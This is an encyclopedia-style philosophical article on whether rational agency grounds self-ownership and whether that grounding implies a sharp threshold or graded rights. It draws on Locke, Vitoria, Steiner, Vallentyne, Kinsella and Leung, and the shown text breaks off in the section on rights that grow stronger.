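# Rational Agency and Self-Ownership: Whether Reason Marks a Moral Threshold, and Where the Line Could Be Drawn

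## What self-ownership and rational agency mean

Self-ownership is the thesis that people have the rights over their own bodies and minds that owners have over things. It is most closely associated with libertarianism, a family of political theories that strictly limits what anyone, including a government, may force a person to do. Weaker versions are much more widely accepted, since most people think a stranger may not cut, kiss or hit them without their permission. Defenders of self-ownership usually argue that people own themselves because they can weigh reasons, choose among options and act on their choices, a capacity philosophers call rational agency. People have this capacity to very different degrees, so anyone who bases self-ownership on it has to say how much is enough.

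Suppose a surgeon recommends the same operation to two patients, an adult of sound mind and a four-year-old child, and both refuse. The surgeon must accept the adult's refusal, and operating anyway would be an assault for which the surgeon owes damages, however sensible the operation was. The child's parents and the surgeon may comfort her, explain, and perhaps wait a week, but if she needs the operation they may go ahead over her protest. Yet her body is as much her own as the adult's is his, the operation will hurt her no less, and she may object more strongly. The usual explanation is that the adult can weigh the operation's harms against its benefits, and the child cannot, or cannot do so well enough. That explanation depends on what it means to own a body and what it means to reason, and both ideas have several parts.

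### The parts of ownership

Ownership is a bundle of separate rights. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) sorted rights into four elements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry illustrates with a computer. Its owner has a claim that others not use it, meaning they owe the owner a duty not to use it. The owner also has a liberty to use it, meaning the owner has no duty not to. Powers allow the owner to change other people's duties by lending or selling the computer, and an immunity prevents anyone else from changing those duties. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, extends a similar list from things to persons, adding rights to compensation and enforcement.

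The claim against others using one's body is very broad, because "use" here covers every way one agent can physically affect another, including touching, moving and cutting. The surgeon violates this right by operating on the unwilling adult.

The liberty to use one's own body does not permit every use of it. In Vallentyne's example, a punch on the nose is wrong because it uses someone else's nose without permission, even though nobody else has a say over the fist as such. The liberty does exclude claims by others on one's body or labour. At full strength, this means that a person initially owes nobody any personal help, not even pushing a button to stop a terrorist's bomb. Vallentyne admits that this is hard to accept and tries to soften it, for instance by granting that helping is highly desirable without being a duty.

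Self-owners have the power to waive their rights by consenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry points out that boxing and assault may involve the same blows, but the boxer has agreed to them. This power is complete only if the owner's consent is enough by itself. Vallentyne imagines a rule under which others may kiss you only if everybody agrees to it. You could veto any kiss but could not permit one on your own, so everyone would jointly control whether you may be kissed. A four-year-old has even less control over surgery, since she can neither authorise it herself nor prevent it if her parents consent.

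A person who waives a right permits someone else to do what it would otherwise forbid, but keeps the right. Transferring a right gives it to someone else, as when people donate a kidney or commit themselves to painting a neighbour's house. At the extreme, the power to transfer would let people sell themselves into slavery, and defenders of self-ownership disagree about whether such a sale would be valid. Vallentyne accepts it if the choice was well informed. Others hold that control over a will cannot pass to another person, or that the sale destroys the autonomy that ownership was meant to serve.

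An immunity protects the whole bundle against loss without consent. If a parliament declared every second kidney public property, the declaration would change the law but would not remove the moral right. Vallentyne similarly argues that slaves in the American South before the Civil War fully owned themselves morally, although they legally belonged to others, and that this is why their enslavement was so great an injustice. Agents start out owning themselves fully, on this account, but the immunity does not prevent them from losing some of their rights by wronging others or making binding agreements. The right to compensation requires anyone who uses a body without permission to compensate its owner, and rights of enforcement allow people to stop or punish violations.

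Full self-ownership is defined as the strongest set of these rights that one person can hold while everyone else holds the same rights over everything else, but no single set is strongest. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka concede to the legal scholar Barbara Fried that giving victims stronger rights to compensation leaves wrongdoers with a weaker immunity to loss, and that the definition does not settle the balance between the two. This problem does not affect rights of control, which are the rights at issue in the two hospital refusals.

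Self-ownership can be less than full in two ways. Someone may lack one of its component rights, such as the power to transfer, or may have them all with less than full force, so that a right gives way when, say, a catastrophe threatens. If the claim against being used has full force, it never gives way, and injuring one person slightly to save millions is unjust. Vallentyne accepts this, adding that reasonable and decent people would act unjustly in such a case. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka also describe a looser version for cases like that of a firefighter who, while putting out a dangerous blaze, accidentally sends a chip of stone flying that lightly hits a bystander's hand a hundred yards away. Most people with libertarian leanings do not want to call that a violation.

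Because the parts of the bundle can be held separately and in different strengths, the meaning of "own" does not make ownership all or nothing. Vallentyne and colleagues accept that ownership comes in degrees and forms, and their thesis is that agents, as a matter of moral fact, own themselves fully or nearly so. The claim that a fourteen-year-old owns more of himself than a four-year-old does is therefore coherent, but showing that it is true requires a moral argument.

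### What counts as rational agency

Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism, Self-Ownership and Consensual Killing*, describes self-owners as "beings capable of robust rational choice". Who counts as a self-owner depends largely on what "robust" means and which ability has to be robust, because at least four different abilities are called reason.

The simplest of the four is pursuing goals. A child who hides under the bed to avoid the hospital has a goal and acts on it, and so does a dog that struggles on the vet's table. Choosing between options is more demanding, because the chooser must have two or more courses of action in mind and settle on one, as the child does when she picks which arm gets the needle. Planning over time means keeping a distant aim steady and ordering present steps towards it, including unpleasant ones, as a patient does when she accepts six weeks of pain so that she can walk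 next year. The most demanding is judging one's own reasons. A patient does this when she notices that she is refusing treatment because she fears needles, and asks whether that fear is a good reason to refuse.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whether artificial systems could come to matter morally, draws similar distinctions under different names. Intentional agency is the pursuit of goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. Reflective agency adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs and desires. Rational agency, in the paper's narrower use of the term, adds the ability to ask whether those attitudes are justified and to adopt principles as rules of conduct. The paper sets aside a broader sense in which anything that senses and responds to its surroundings is an agent, since that would include thermostats. It adds that each level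 comes in different kinds and degrees of sophistication, and that many animals appear to have all three in a limited form.

All four abilities are scalar, meaning that a being can have more or less of them. But where the line falls also depends on which ability is chosen, even before anyone specifies how much of it is required. If pursuing goals is what counts, the child owns herself and so does the dog. If choosing between options counts, the child probably still does. If a self-owner must be able to plan across years or judge his or her own reasons, the child does not own herself, and some adults may not either. Two philosophers could agree that a self-owner needs "a modest competence" and still draw the line in different places because they have different competences in mind. So the boundary problem, the difficulty of saying without arbitrariness how much rational agency is enough, includes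 the question of which kind of rational agency counts.

A person's capacity to choose is also distinct from the quality of a particular choice. Vallentyne says consent is valid when it is reasonably free, reflective and well informed, but he leaves open what "reasonably" requires. An adult whose surgeon lied about the risks has not validly consented to the operation. The surgeon wronged her because she still owns her body. Self-ownership depends on the standing capacity to choose, which a person keeps despite making many bad decisions.

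A binary property is one that a being either has or lacks, with no degrees in between, such as being a member of parliament. A range property is the binary property of having some scalar property within a given range. Legal adulthood is an example. Age rises continuously, but where the law sets adulthood at eighteen, a person of nineteen and a person of ninety are equally adults. Being inside a circle is also a range property, since points inside it lie at different distances from its centre but are all equally inside.

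The philosopher John Rawls brought the idea into the debate about equality. Andersson's *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality* reports that Rawls held that people are equally entitled to justice because they are moral persons, and that being a moral person is a range property. It rests on two capacities that come in degrees, one for forming and pursuing a view of what is worth having in life and one for understanding principles of justice and acting on them. Anyone with enough of both is a moral person, and Rawls thought the overwhelming majority of humankind has enough, though he did not specify the minimum in detail. His account covers only distributive justice, the question of how the members of a society should share what they produce together, and not who owns a body. A defender of equal self-ownership can still borrow the idea of a range property.

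### Two conceptions of a right

The child on the operating table has rights, regardless of how much her refusal counts. A surgeon who tried out a new technique on her for his own training would wrong her, even if her parents had signed the consent form. Philosophers disagree about what a right does for its holder, and that disagreement bears directly on the difference between the two patients.

On one conception, rights protect choices. Someone who has a right controls another person's duty and can insist on it or cancel it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the holder "a small scale sovereign" over that duty. This conception fits property well. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it implies that beings who cannot exercise control cannot have rights, so an infant or a comatose adult has no right not to be tortured. It also rules out rights that their holders cannot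 give up, such as the right many people believe they have against enslavement.

On the rival conception, rights protect interests, and someone has a right because the duty it places on others makes its holder better off. This view includes infants, animals and comatose adults, whom the other conception excludes. But interests and rights often do not coincide. A man whose wife holds the winning lottery ticket has a strong interest in the payout but no right to it, and a judge's right to pass a life sentence does not rest on any benefit to the judge.

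Vallentyne rejects the assumption that all rights must be of one sort. He holds that beings that are sentient (able to feel) but not autonomous, including children, animals and incapacitated adults, have rights that protect their well-being, while autonomous agents have rights that protect their choices. For autonomous agents, the will is "lexically prior" to well-being, which means that no amount of benefit outweighs a valid refusal. Even when a person takes drugs that will damage their later capacity for choice, Vallentyne thinks others should respect the present decision, provided it is sufficiently informed, reflective and free.

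This explains the two verdicts in the hospital. Operating on the adult against his will wrongs him even if it does him a great deal of good. Operating on the child against her will wrongs her only if it is bad for her, and her protest matters only so far as it bears on her welfare. Both patients therefore have moral status, meaning that others owe them duties for their own sake, but the line between them determines what kind of protection they get. The change is abrupt, because a refusal that outweighs any benefit just above the line has no authority of its own just below it, though perhaps made for nearly the same reasons.

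### The argument in four steps

These definitions allow a short statement of the difficulty.

1. Rational agency grounds self-ownership: a being owns itself because it can reason and choose.
2. Self-ownership is all or nothing, and it is equal among all who have it.
3. Rational agency comes in degrees.
4. So some degree of rational agency must make the whole difference between owning oneself and not owning oneself.

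The conclusion follows only if some beings with a little rational agency do not own themselves. Someone could deny this and say that even the smallest degree of rational agency is enough for self-ownership. The four-year-old would then own herself, and the surgeon would not be allowed to operate on her. Hardly anyone accepts this, so the threshold must be higher.

The threshold view, which Vallentyne's libertarianism exemplifies, accepts all four steps. Because it accepts the last, it has to explain which degree makes the difference and why the degree just below it does not. The graded view denies (2). Its supporters can say that the rights in the bundle arrive one by one, or grow stronger, as the capacity to reason grows. Since (2) makes two claims, one could also deny only one of them, for example by holding that rights grow through childhood but are equal among adults. Those who base rights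 over the body on something other than reason, such as the capacity to feel, deny (1), but they still have to explain why the adult's refusal has an authority that the child's lacks.

Almost nobody denies (3) outright. Defenders of equality who rely on a range property accept that reasoning ability varies and amend (1) instead. They base self-ownership on having enough of that ability, a condition that everyone with enough meets equally. This makes (1) and (2) compatible, but (4) remains because the range has to begin at some degree of ability.

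## The case for a threshold: beings capable of reason own themselves

Defenders of the threshold view must first explain why reason should matter so much. The oldest explanations come from disputes about conquest and kingship, and modern libertarians have reworked them without the theology.

### Vitoria and Locke

In 1539 the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured on whether Spain could lawfully take the lands of the peoples of the Americas. One argument for doing so was that the inhabitants were what Aristotle had called slaves by nature, too dull to own anything. In *The First Relectio* Vitoria therefore had to decide whether an owner must be able to reason.

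Some writers had defined ownership, or dominion, as simply the right to put a thing to one's own use. By that definition, cattle own the grass they eat, and one author also claimed that the stars have a right to shine. Vitoria replied that whoever has a right can be wronged, and that nobody wrongs a wolf by keeping it from its prey, or the sun by shutting a window. He concluded that creatures without reason have no rights, and added that they do not even own themselves, since people may kill them for pleasure. He also used Thomas Aquinas's argument that animals are not masters of their own acts because they lack the power of choice, and that a creature that is not master of its own acts cannot be master of anything else.

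The argument from Aquinas seems to exclude young children as well, and Vitoria saw the difficulty. He admitted that a boy who cannot yet reason looks much like an animal, but argued that the boy can suffer a wrong, and so has rights and can own things. Children can also inherit, and a ward's estate must belong to the ward, since neither the guardian nor anyone else owns it. Vitoria thought that people who will never have the use of reason can seemingly be owners too, though he left it to lawyers to decide whether they could hold property under civil law. Indigenous Americans were an easier case because they had magistrates, laws, marriage, workshops and trade, all of which require reason. He thought they would still have been owners even if they had been as stupid as their detractors alleged, though he conceded that this might have given others some right to govern them.

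Vitoria used two tests, and they give opposite answers about the child. The power of choice excludes both the boy and the wolf. The ability to suffer a wrong includes the boy, but it excludes the wolf only because Vitoria took it as obvious that nobody can wrong a wolf. His position depends on the belief that children already bear the image of God and exist for their own sake, while animals exist for the sake of people. He avoids the boundary problem by drawing the line between kinds of creature rather than degrees of ability, but most modern defenders of self-ownership would not accept the premise this requires.

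John Locke placed the threshold within a human life, at the point where a child becomes able to reason. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) he held that "every man has a property in his own person" (section 27). He was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who derived the power of kings from the power of fathers, so he had to explain why fathers may rule their children without conceding that kings may rule their subjects in the same way. He argued (sections 54 to 63) that a free person directs his or her own actions within the law of reason. Nobody is subject to a law they cannot know, and people know this law only through reason, so a child who cannot yet reason is not subject to it and is not yet free. Locke wrote that we are "born free, as we are born rational", meaning that infants exercise neither freedom nor reason and that age brings both together.

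In the meantime parents have a power over the child that comes from their duty to raise it. Locke compared this power to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off, leaving father and son equally free. People who never acquire reason stay under the government of others for life. Among those who do acquire it, Locke allowed that age, virtue or talent may earn some people precedence, but not authority over anyone else. He did not think people fully own themselves. He held that God made them, so they may not kill themselves or sell themselves into slavery. Modern threshold theorists agree with Locke that reason brings freedom and that differences among reasoning adults do not affect it, but most want to defend this view without appealing to God.

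### Only choosers can hold rights that protect choices

One way to do so starts from the concept of a right. In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Steiner (2009) adopts the view that rights protect choices, and he argues for a threshold roughly as follows.

1. To have a right is to control someone else's duty, so that the holder alone may waive it or insist on it.
2. To own something is to hold rights of this kind over it.
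3. Only a being that can choose is able to control a duty.
4. So only a being that can choose can own anything, itself included.

The argument depends mostly on (1). Steiner points out that property rights already work this way. He also objects that if rights protected interests, other people could exercise someone's rights for that person's own good, which he thinks no libertarian can accept. The conception also fits the view that rights let people settle who decides without agreeing on whose purposes matter more. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 1996), a critical review of Steiner's main book, compares rights to the rules of the road. A driver with the right of way does not have to prove that her errand is more important than anyone else's. On this view, a being that makes no decisions has no use for rights.

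But (4) gives only a necessary condition for self-ownership. A slave can choose, and somebody who thinks slavery just could accept all four steps. Steiner fills this gap by deriving self-ownership from a basic right to equal freedom, and by appealing to the nearly universal conviction that slave-owners have no just title to what their slaves make. He thinks the clearest explanation is that slaves own their labour because they own themselves.

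The argument also leaves open how high the threshold is. A four-year-old can lend a friend her doll and ask for it back, so she would already be an owner if ownership required only the ability to waive a duty and insist on it. Steiner puts the line at adulthood, or moral agency, which requires a further premise about whose waivers count.

Steiner's treatment of children below the line is the least attractive part of his theory, because on the choice conception they have no rights at all. He wants to tax parents whose children have valuable genes and give the money to the parents of less fortunate children to develop their children's abilities. If some of those parents spend the money on themselves, they violate no right of the child, who cannot hold one. Steiner tentatively answers that the child, once grown, could demand compensation for any lasting damage, but on that view a child who died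 at nine would never have had a claim against anyone.

Vitoria's ward is a difficult case for this theory. The law has long allowed small children to own houses and land while guardians make the decisions for them, and most people would say that a guardian who embezzles the rent wrongs the child. Steiner could say that someone else holds the right and the child merely benefits from it. He makes a similar claim about the right not to be enslaved, which people apparently cannot waive. He says it belongs to the state officials who can decide whether to prosecute. The reviewer replies that Steiner has considered only two theories of rights and that the things people call rights do not form such a neat category. If the reviewer is correct, (1) is not true of all rights, and a defender of the threshold needs an argument that applies to agents in particular.

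### Separate lives and the authority of the will

Vallentyne offers such an argument, starting from the idea that each agent has a separate life to lead. Suppose that using force against one person would lower that person's well-being by 4 units and raise that of two others by 5 each. Total well-being would rise, which counts in favour of using force. Vallentyne objects that if others may use people whenever doing so raises total well-being, those people are pawns with little effective control over what happens to them.

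Because he thinks a person's claim against being used can never be overridden, he also rejects forcing medical experiments on one person, even if they would eliminate a widespread disease. He expects few readers to agree, and he notes that his main argument, against forcibly preventing assisted suicide, does not depend on this view.

This shows at most that others may not use a person for the general good. It does not show that the person's own consent should control the matter, since rights that protected well-being would also rule out the experiments. Vallentyne therefore considers how an agent's rights might protect interests. If they protected well-being alone, the agent's will would not help determine what others owe. If they also protected an interest in autonomy, a large enough gain in well-being might override a considered refusal. A theorist could prevent that by always ranking autonomy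 above well-being. But people have an interest in keeping their ability to choose as well as in having their choices respected, so others could then frustrate a present choice to preserve future ones. Vallentyne concludes that the right response to autonomy is to respect it, not to promote it, and that only choice-protecting rights do this.

Vallentyne's line, unlike Steiner's, leaves children and animals with rights that protect their interests. But the separateness of lives cannot be what draws the line, since a child is as separate from other people as an adult is, and forced experiments on her would be at least as bad. The difference between child and adult depends entirely on the further claim that a robustly rational will takes priority over well-being. Vallentyne supports this claim by showing what goes wrong without it for competent adults. His examples are good evidence that competent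 adults' refusals have a special authority, but weaker evidence that this authority appears all at once, because they all involve people far above any plausible threshold.

### Command over one's own body

Murray Rothbard, an American economist and a founder of modern libertarianism, thought that each person discovers self-ownership by finding that the mind commands the body. He also argued by elimination. If people do not own themselves, then either one class of people owns another, or everyone owns an equal share of everyone else. The first cannot be a rule for all human beings alike. Under the second, nobody could do anything without the whole world's approval, and the human race would soon die out.

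Kinsella (2006), in *How We Come To Own Ourselves*, argues that people own their bodies because they directly control them. On this view, property rules exist to prevent conflict over things that people cannot all use as they please, and they can do this only by awarding each thing to the claimant with the best objective link to it, meaning a link that anyone can check. For unowned land that link is first use, and for a body it is direct control. In an example Kinsella takes from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a man says he will lift his arm and then lifts it. Anyone else can lift it only by first using their own body. Direct control therefore comes before indirect control, and whoever claims another's body presupposes ownership of their own. Hoppe adds that giving a body to anyone but its direct controller makes conflict unavoidable, because the direct controller cannot hand over that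 control while alive.

An objection to arguments of this kind dates back to Vitoria. One writer he criticised had suggested that dominion sometimes just means power, as when fire has dominion over water. Vitoria answered that in this sense a robber has dominion over his victim. A man's control of his arm does not settle who ought to control it. Hoppe tries to close this gap with his remark about conflict, but the same reasoning would apply to horses. A horse cannot hand over direct control of its legs either, and horses frequently resist their riders, yet Kinsella does not think people are forbidden to own horses.

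Kinsella deals with animals by adding a second requirement, that only a rational agent has rights. He relies here on Hoppe's view that rights belong to beings who can argue with one another about norms. Ownership of a body then requires "rational agency + direct control". Control no longer affects where the line falls, because the adult, the four-year-old and the horse all have it. The line depends instead on the claim that only those who can argue about rights can have them, which faces the same difficulty about children as Steiner's theory. Keeping control as a requirement also has the unwelcome result that a person with total paralysis and a perfectly clear mind would fail Hoppe's test of the arm.

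Kinsella wavers about childhood for the same reason. In one passage, a child with rights already owns its body because it controls it, and the parents are guardians who decide on its behalf. In another, the child becomes a full owner only on reaching "sufficient rational agency". He does not specify when that happens, though he mentions Rothbard's rule of thumb that a child who can run away has come of age. Rothbard's elimination argument does not help to choose between these two views. He rejects class ownership because it divides humanity into owners and owned, but a rule that denies self-ownership to children does the same. A defender can reply that the rule treats everyone alike because everyone passes from one group to the other, but some people never gain sufficient rational agency.

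### Do parents own the children they make?

Libertarians usually hold that people come to own things by working on them. Parents work hard to produce a child, so they seem to own the child. Steiner calls this the paradox of universal self-ownership. In the 2022 doctoral thesis *Priority of Individual Sovereignty*, Leung derives a contradiction from the following claims, slightly simplified here.

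1. Every being with a certain capacity, such as the capacity to choose, owns itself.
2. Whoever works on a thing in the right way owns it.
3. While a thing has an owner, nobody else comes to own it.
4. Parents work on their children in the right way.

By (2) and (4), the parents own the child. By (3), the child does not own himself as long as they keep their title. But when he acquires the capacity to choose, he owns himself by (1), whether or not they have released him. So the four claims cannot all be true. Either the child does not own himself, or the parents lose their property without agreeing to it. Leung reports that this choice is called "Okin's Dilemma."

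Filmer had accepted the first option. On his reading of the Bible, God made the human species and gave ownership of it to Adam, whose title passed down to a single living heir, who owned himself and rightfully ruled everybody else. Locke instead rejected the last claim on the list, arguing that parents do not make their children in the sense that matters. Children, he held, are God's workmanship, and parents merely have charge of them.

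Steiner looks for a secular version of Locke's way of denying that people are owned by their parents. Every person begins with genetic information that even the first persons did not make, because it came from creatures who were neither persons nor products of anyone's labour. That information is therefore a natural resource, like land, and the parents' title to the child is subject to whatever rule governs natural resources. Steiner suggests that this rule could end the title when the child reaches moral agency. He thinks it would be a mistake simply to declare that everyone is a self-owner. If the labour of bearing and raising a child earns no title, others may say that no labour does. The declaration would also leave it unclear who should pay when his three-year-old son damages a neighbour's property.

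Several objections to the genetic argument seem decisive. Leung notes that parents who use genetic information do not use it up or keep others from using it, so it is doubtful that they take anything from anybody. If they do, they could pay for it and own the result, as a farmer who buys seed owns the crop. The 1996 reviewer adds that the argument also threatens adults' self-ownership. Adults did not make their genes either, so if unowned genes weaken the parents' title to the child, they should equally weaken the child's later title to himself.

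Steiner gives no support for the threshold. Elsewhere in the same paper, he holds that everyone has a claim to an equal share of the value of natural resources, which is why he wants to tax valuable genes. A rule like that might give strangers a share in the value of a child, but it does not end the parents' title when the child grows up, just as it does not end someone's ownership of a field after eighteen years. The reviewer observes that Steiner just assumes this time limit. His theory that only moral agents can own things explains, at most, why the child cannot take over the title earlier. It does not explain why the parents' ownership ends at all.

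Kinsella's paper lists other ways to avoid the conclusion that parents own their children. Decent parents would free their children, or perhaps a benevolent ancestor long ago freed a whole line of descent on condition that each generation free the next. Neither argument rules out a brutal parent selling a child. A better argument is that whoever creates another person's need has a duty to meet it, as someone who pushes a person into a lake has a duty to rescue them. For parents, this would include a duty to free the child at a suitable age. Kinsella finds this argument attractive but unnecessary, because he thinks first use was never the test for owning bodies.

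Leung proposes a test for whether such an exception is ad hoc. Its defender must name the condition that makes people owners of the land they clear or the tools they build, then explain why parents who work on a child's body do not meet the corresponding condition. This is hard for a theorist who derives all ownership from one principle, because the same condition must then explain ownership of both bodies and things. It is easier for a theorist who justifies the two separately. People might own land because it is crucial to their plans, and own their bodies because they are those bodies. Vallentyne's view passes the test in a similar way. He says that creators do not own a product that has moral standing of its own, and that parents therefore do not own their children, "at least not once they become autonomous agents". He would say the same of a scientist who built a sentient and autonomous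 robot.

So a threshold can end the parents' title on principle, provided that people own themselves because they can reason and not because of labour. The defender then limits the labour principle to things that are not agents. But then it is hard to see why the parents ever had a title. On Vallentyne's view an infant has moral standing too, and if standing defeats a maker's claim, it does so from the start. The reviewer suggests in a footnote that parents may be stewards, who must do what they think best for the child, hand over control as the child becomes able to decide, and lose the position if they act in bad faith. This is close to Locke's view, and it removes the paradox. It also weakens the case for a single threshold, because a steward can hand over control gradually, whereas ownership passes at a single moment.

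### Asleep, drunk or delirious

Nobody reasons all the time. People sleep, get drunk, run high fevers and go under anaesthetic. If people owned themselves only while they were reasoning, they would lose self-ownership whenever they fell asleep, and a surgeon could do whatever was good for an unconscious patient, including operations she had refused that morning.

Defenders of the threshold reply that the capacity for reason matters, not its exercise. A sleeping swimmer can still swim, in the sense that she will need no lessons when she wakes, and a sleeping adult can still weigh reasons in the same sense. Vallentyne relies on this distinction when he separates people's interest in keeping their capacity for choice from their interest in having its exercise respected. Locke relied on it when he said that infants are born rational without the exercise of reason.

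Locke's use of the idea of capacity shows how broad it can be. A sleeper has the ability to reason but is not using it. A delirious patient has the ability too, but illness is blocking it, and waking him would not restore it. A newborn does not have it yet but will normally acquire it as she grows. Defenders of a threshold need a sense of "capacity" that includes the sleeper and the patient but excludes the newborn. Otherwise, infants own themselves and surgeons may not treat them without their consent.

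Defenders of the threshold can better explain why a delirious patient counts as rational and a newborn does not by looking to the past than to the future. If the patient counts because his reason will come back next week, the newborn should count too, since the newborn's reason will also arrive, only later. But before he fell ill, the patient had plans, gave some permissions and refused others, and other people can still defer to those decisions, whereas the newborn has made none. This fits Vallentyne's view that valid past consent can permit what happens now, and it explains why permission given before an anaesthetic lasts through the operation.

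The appeal to the past has trouble with people whose reason will never return. Steiner holds that the dead have no rights because they can no longer waive anything, and he accepts that nobody therefore has a moral power to leave property to heirs. The reviewer asks whether, if a man dies after posting a parcel, others may intercept it and put its contents into a common fund, and Steiner said that they may. A patient who will never wake cannot waive anything either, so it is not clear how Steiner could say that the patient still owns himself.

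Vallentyne has a related difficulty with time. A person who consents today may object for the rest of his or her life, so it is unclear why today's consent should settle the matter. He calls this "a deep and troubling objection" and admits that he has no theoretically satisfying reply. He suggests that a person's present stage, which has the power to act, also has the authority to speak for the later stages, within the limits of earlier commitments. This is reasonable for a smoker who will regret smoking. But when the patient is delirious, the present stage is the least able to speak for the others, so the defender has to let an earlier stage speak for the patient.

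### Wall's objection from mild paternalism

The appeal to capacity protects sleepers and drunks against strangers, but it also seems to rule out helping them without their permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a principled objection to clearly wrong forms of paternalism among the attractions of full self-ownership. Wall (2009), in *Self-ownership and paternalism*, argues that full self-ownership condemns harmless forms too. In one of his examples, somebody stops a man, for his own good, from taking a drug that he has made an informed choice to take, which is hard paternalism. In the other, somebody holds back a woman who is about to walk over some planks without knowing that they are rotten, which is soft paternalism. Holding her back frustrates nothing that she really wants, since she has no wish to risk her life, and almost everybody approves of it. But she owns her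 body and has not given anyone permission to take hold of it, so if her ownership is full, whoever stops her has wronged her.

Even John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher known for opposing paternalism, allowed this kind of interference. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, he thought it permissible to stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning, and he made similar exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* reports that Feinberg, an American philosopher, similarly thought that preventing people from harming themselves is always a good reason to interfere when their conduct is less than substantially voluntary. Mill and Feinberg can allow this because they consider how well someone is making a particular choice, whereas a threshold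 theorist who looks only at the general capacity to reason has to treat a confused adult and a clear-headed one alike.

The problem is worse for people who are impaired than for Wall's woman, who is only ignorant. Suppose that the adult patient who refused surgery becomes delirious that night and tries to climb out of a fourth-floor window, and a nurse holds him down. If he still owns himself, the nurse wrongs him, because he has not consented. If delirium suspends his self-ownership, the nurse does nothing wrong, but then only his well-being is protected until he recovers, and the surgeon may perform the operation he refused. Neither answer is acceptable, because the nurse should hold him and the surgeon should not operate.

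Vallentyne does not discuss such a case, and what he says supports both sides. His standard for valid consent suggests that the nurse may ignore the patient's struggling, since a delirious man is not reflecting. But the lack of a valid refusal does not amount to permission, and Vallentyne also holds that using someone's body without valid present or past consent infringes that person's rights. The nurse cannot appeal to the gratitude the patient will feel in the morning either, since Vallentyne says that a smoker's later approval would not make it legitimate to stop him from smoking by force.

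He could accept the conclusion but soften it. He grants that using force on one person to help others may sometimes be sensible, all things considered, even though it is wrong, and that whoever does it owes the victim an apology and compensation. The nurse would then have acted wisely but wrongly, yet it is hard to believe that she owes the patient an apology for saving his life.

A more promising reply is to keep the threshold and weaken the rights of beings above it. David Sobel argues in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* that people can't plausibly have equally strong protection against every infringement, however trivial, because too many ordinary activities, such as those that pollute slightly, would then be wrong. Many libertarians agree that the rights are not absolute. Bas van der Vossen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on libertarianism with Vallentyne, reports in Bleeding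 Heart Libertarians' *Libertarianism at SEP (and a few words on Self-Ownership)* that many of the blog's contributors reject self-ownership in its logically strongest form. If a brief, protective grip on the arm is a minor infringement, the danger of the planks can outweigh it.

Leung explains why the nurse may act and the surgeon may not. Weakening the rights does not explain this, since the operation might do the patient more good than the nurse does. On Leung's account, anyone who wants to exercise power over another person must first try to open a channel of communication, if this is feasible and does not put the person at unacceptable risk. One may act without consent only when communication is not feasible or too risky, and must then promote what the person genuinely wants. The passer-by may hold back the woman on the planks because there is no time to warn her and she wants to live.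 The nurse may hold the delirious patient for the same reason. The surgeon may not operate, because the patient has already communicated his refusal.

In Leung's medical example, a surgeon finds an unexpected tumour while operating on an unconscious patient. If the tumour appears benign and a second operation would be only a small burden to the patient, the surgeon should close the wound and ask. If it is malignant, the surgeon may remove it at once, as the patient would want. Leung thinks asking matters even when people don't mind which option they get. Suppose people are indifferent between two vaccines of nearly equal quality. Soft paternalism would favour forcing the slightly better one on them, since this frustrates none of their desires, but respect for self-ownership requires letting them choose.

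On Leung's account, self-ownership is no longer full, because others may sometimes touch a person's body without any consent, past or present. But it is still a threshold view. Above the threshold, a person's own will, so far as others can discover it, determines what they may do to that person's body, whether the person is awake, asleep or delirious.

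## The case for degrees: more reason, stronger or wider rights over oneself

Parents usually give a child authority over her own life gradually. They let a daughter choose her clothes years before they let her choose her doctor, and a refusal they would have ignored when she was three may make them hesitate when she is eleven. Defenders of the graded view think that moral rights over oneself likewise grow with the capacity to reason, instead of taking full effect at a threshold.

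Rights can grow in at least three ways. They can become stronger, so that overriding them takes a better reason. They can become wider and cover more decisions. Or a person can acquire the rights that make up self-ownership at different times, with the claim against assault coming early, the power to consent later, and the power to give parts of oneself away last.

These proposals are easier to compare using four imaginary people whose autonomy is scored from 0 to 1. Anna, who is four, scores 0.2, and Ben, who is fourteen, scores 0.5. Clara and David, both competent adults, score 0.8 and 0.95. A hospital wants bone marrow from each of them to treat strangers, and all four refuse. Taking the marrow anyway would reduce each person's well-being by 1 unit. How large would the benefit to the strangers have to be to justify overriding each refusal? The figures are only illustrative, since nobody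 can measure autonomy or well-being this precisely.

### Rights that grow stronger

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan has developed the idea of graded strength in most detail, mainly to decide how much animals matter. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, he argues that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. On this view, people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish, although Kagan also thinks that the way people now treat animals is a moral horror.

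The same reasoning applies to rights. Kahane and Caviola explain in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?* that Kagan describes a scale of rights in which the strength of a right is the amount of good needed to outweigh it, and he expects strength to follow autonomy or something like it. Any autonomy gives some protection against being used for the benefit of others, and more autonomy gives more protection. Kagan does not himself think that rights of this kind are basic to morality, but he recommends the scale to philosophers who do. Against those who give people rights and animals only interests, he argues that the properties that supposedly justify the division come in degrees, so it is unclear why beings with less of them should not have weaker versions of the same rights. This is also an objection to Vallentyne's view that rights protect the choices of autonomous agents but only the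 well-being of children. Anna makes choices of a sort, and a defender of graded strength will ask why those choices should get no protection.

Suppose that a refusal may be overridden only if the benefit to others exceeds 1 + 20*a*, where *a* is the autonomy of the person refusing. For a being with no autonomy, the benefit would only have to exceed the loss of 1. For Anna it would have to exceed 5, for Ben 11, for Clara 17 and for David 20.

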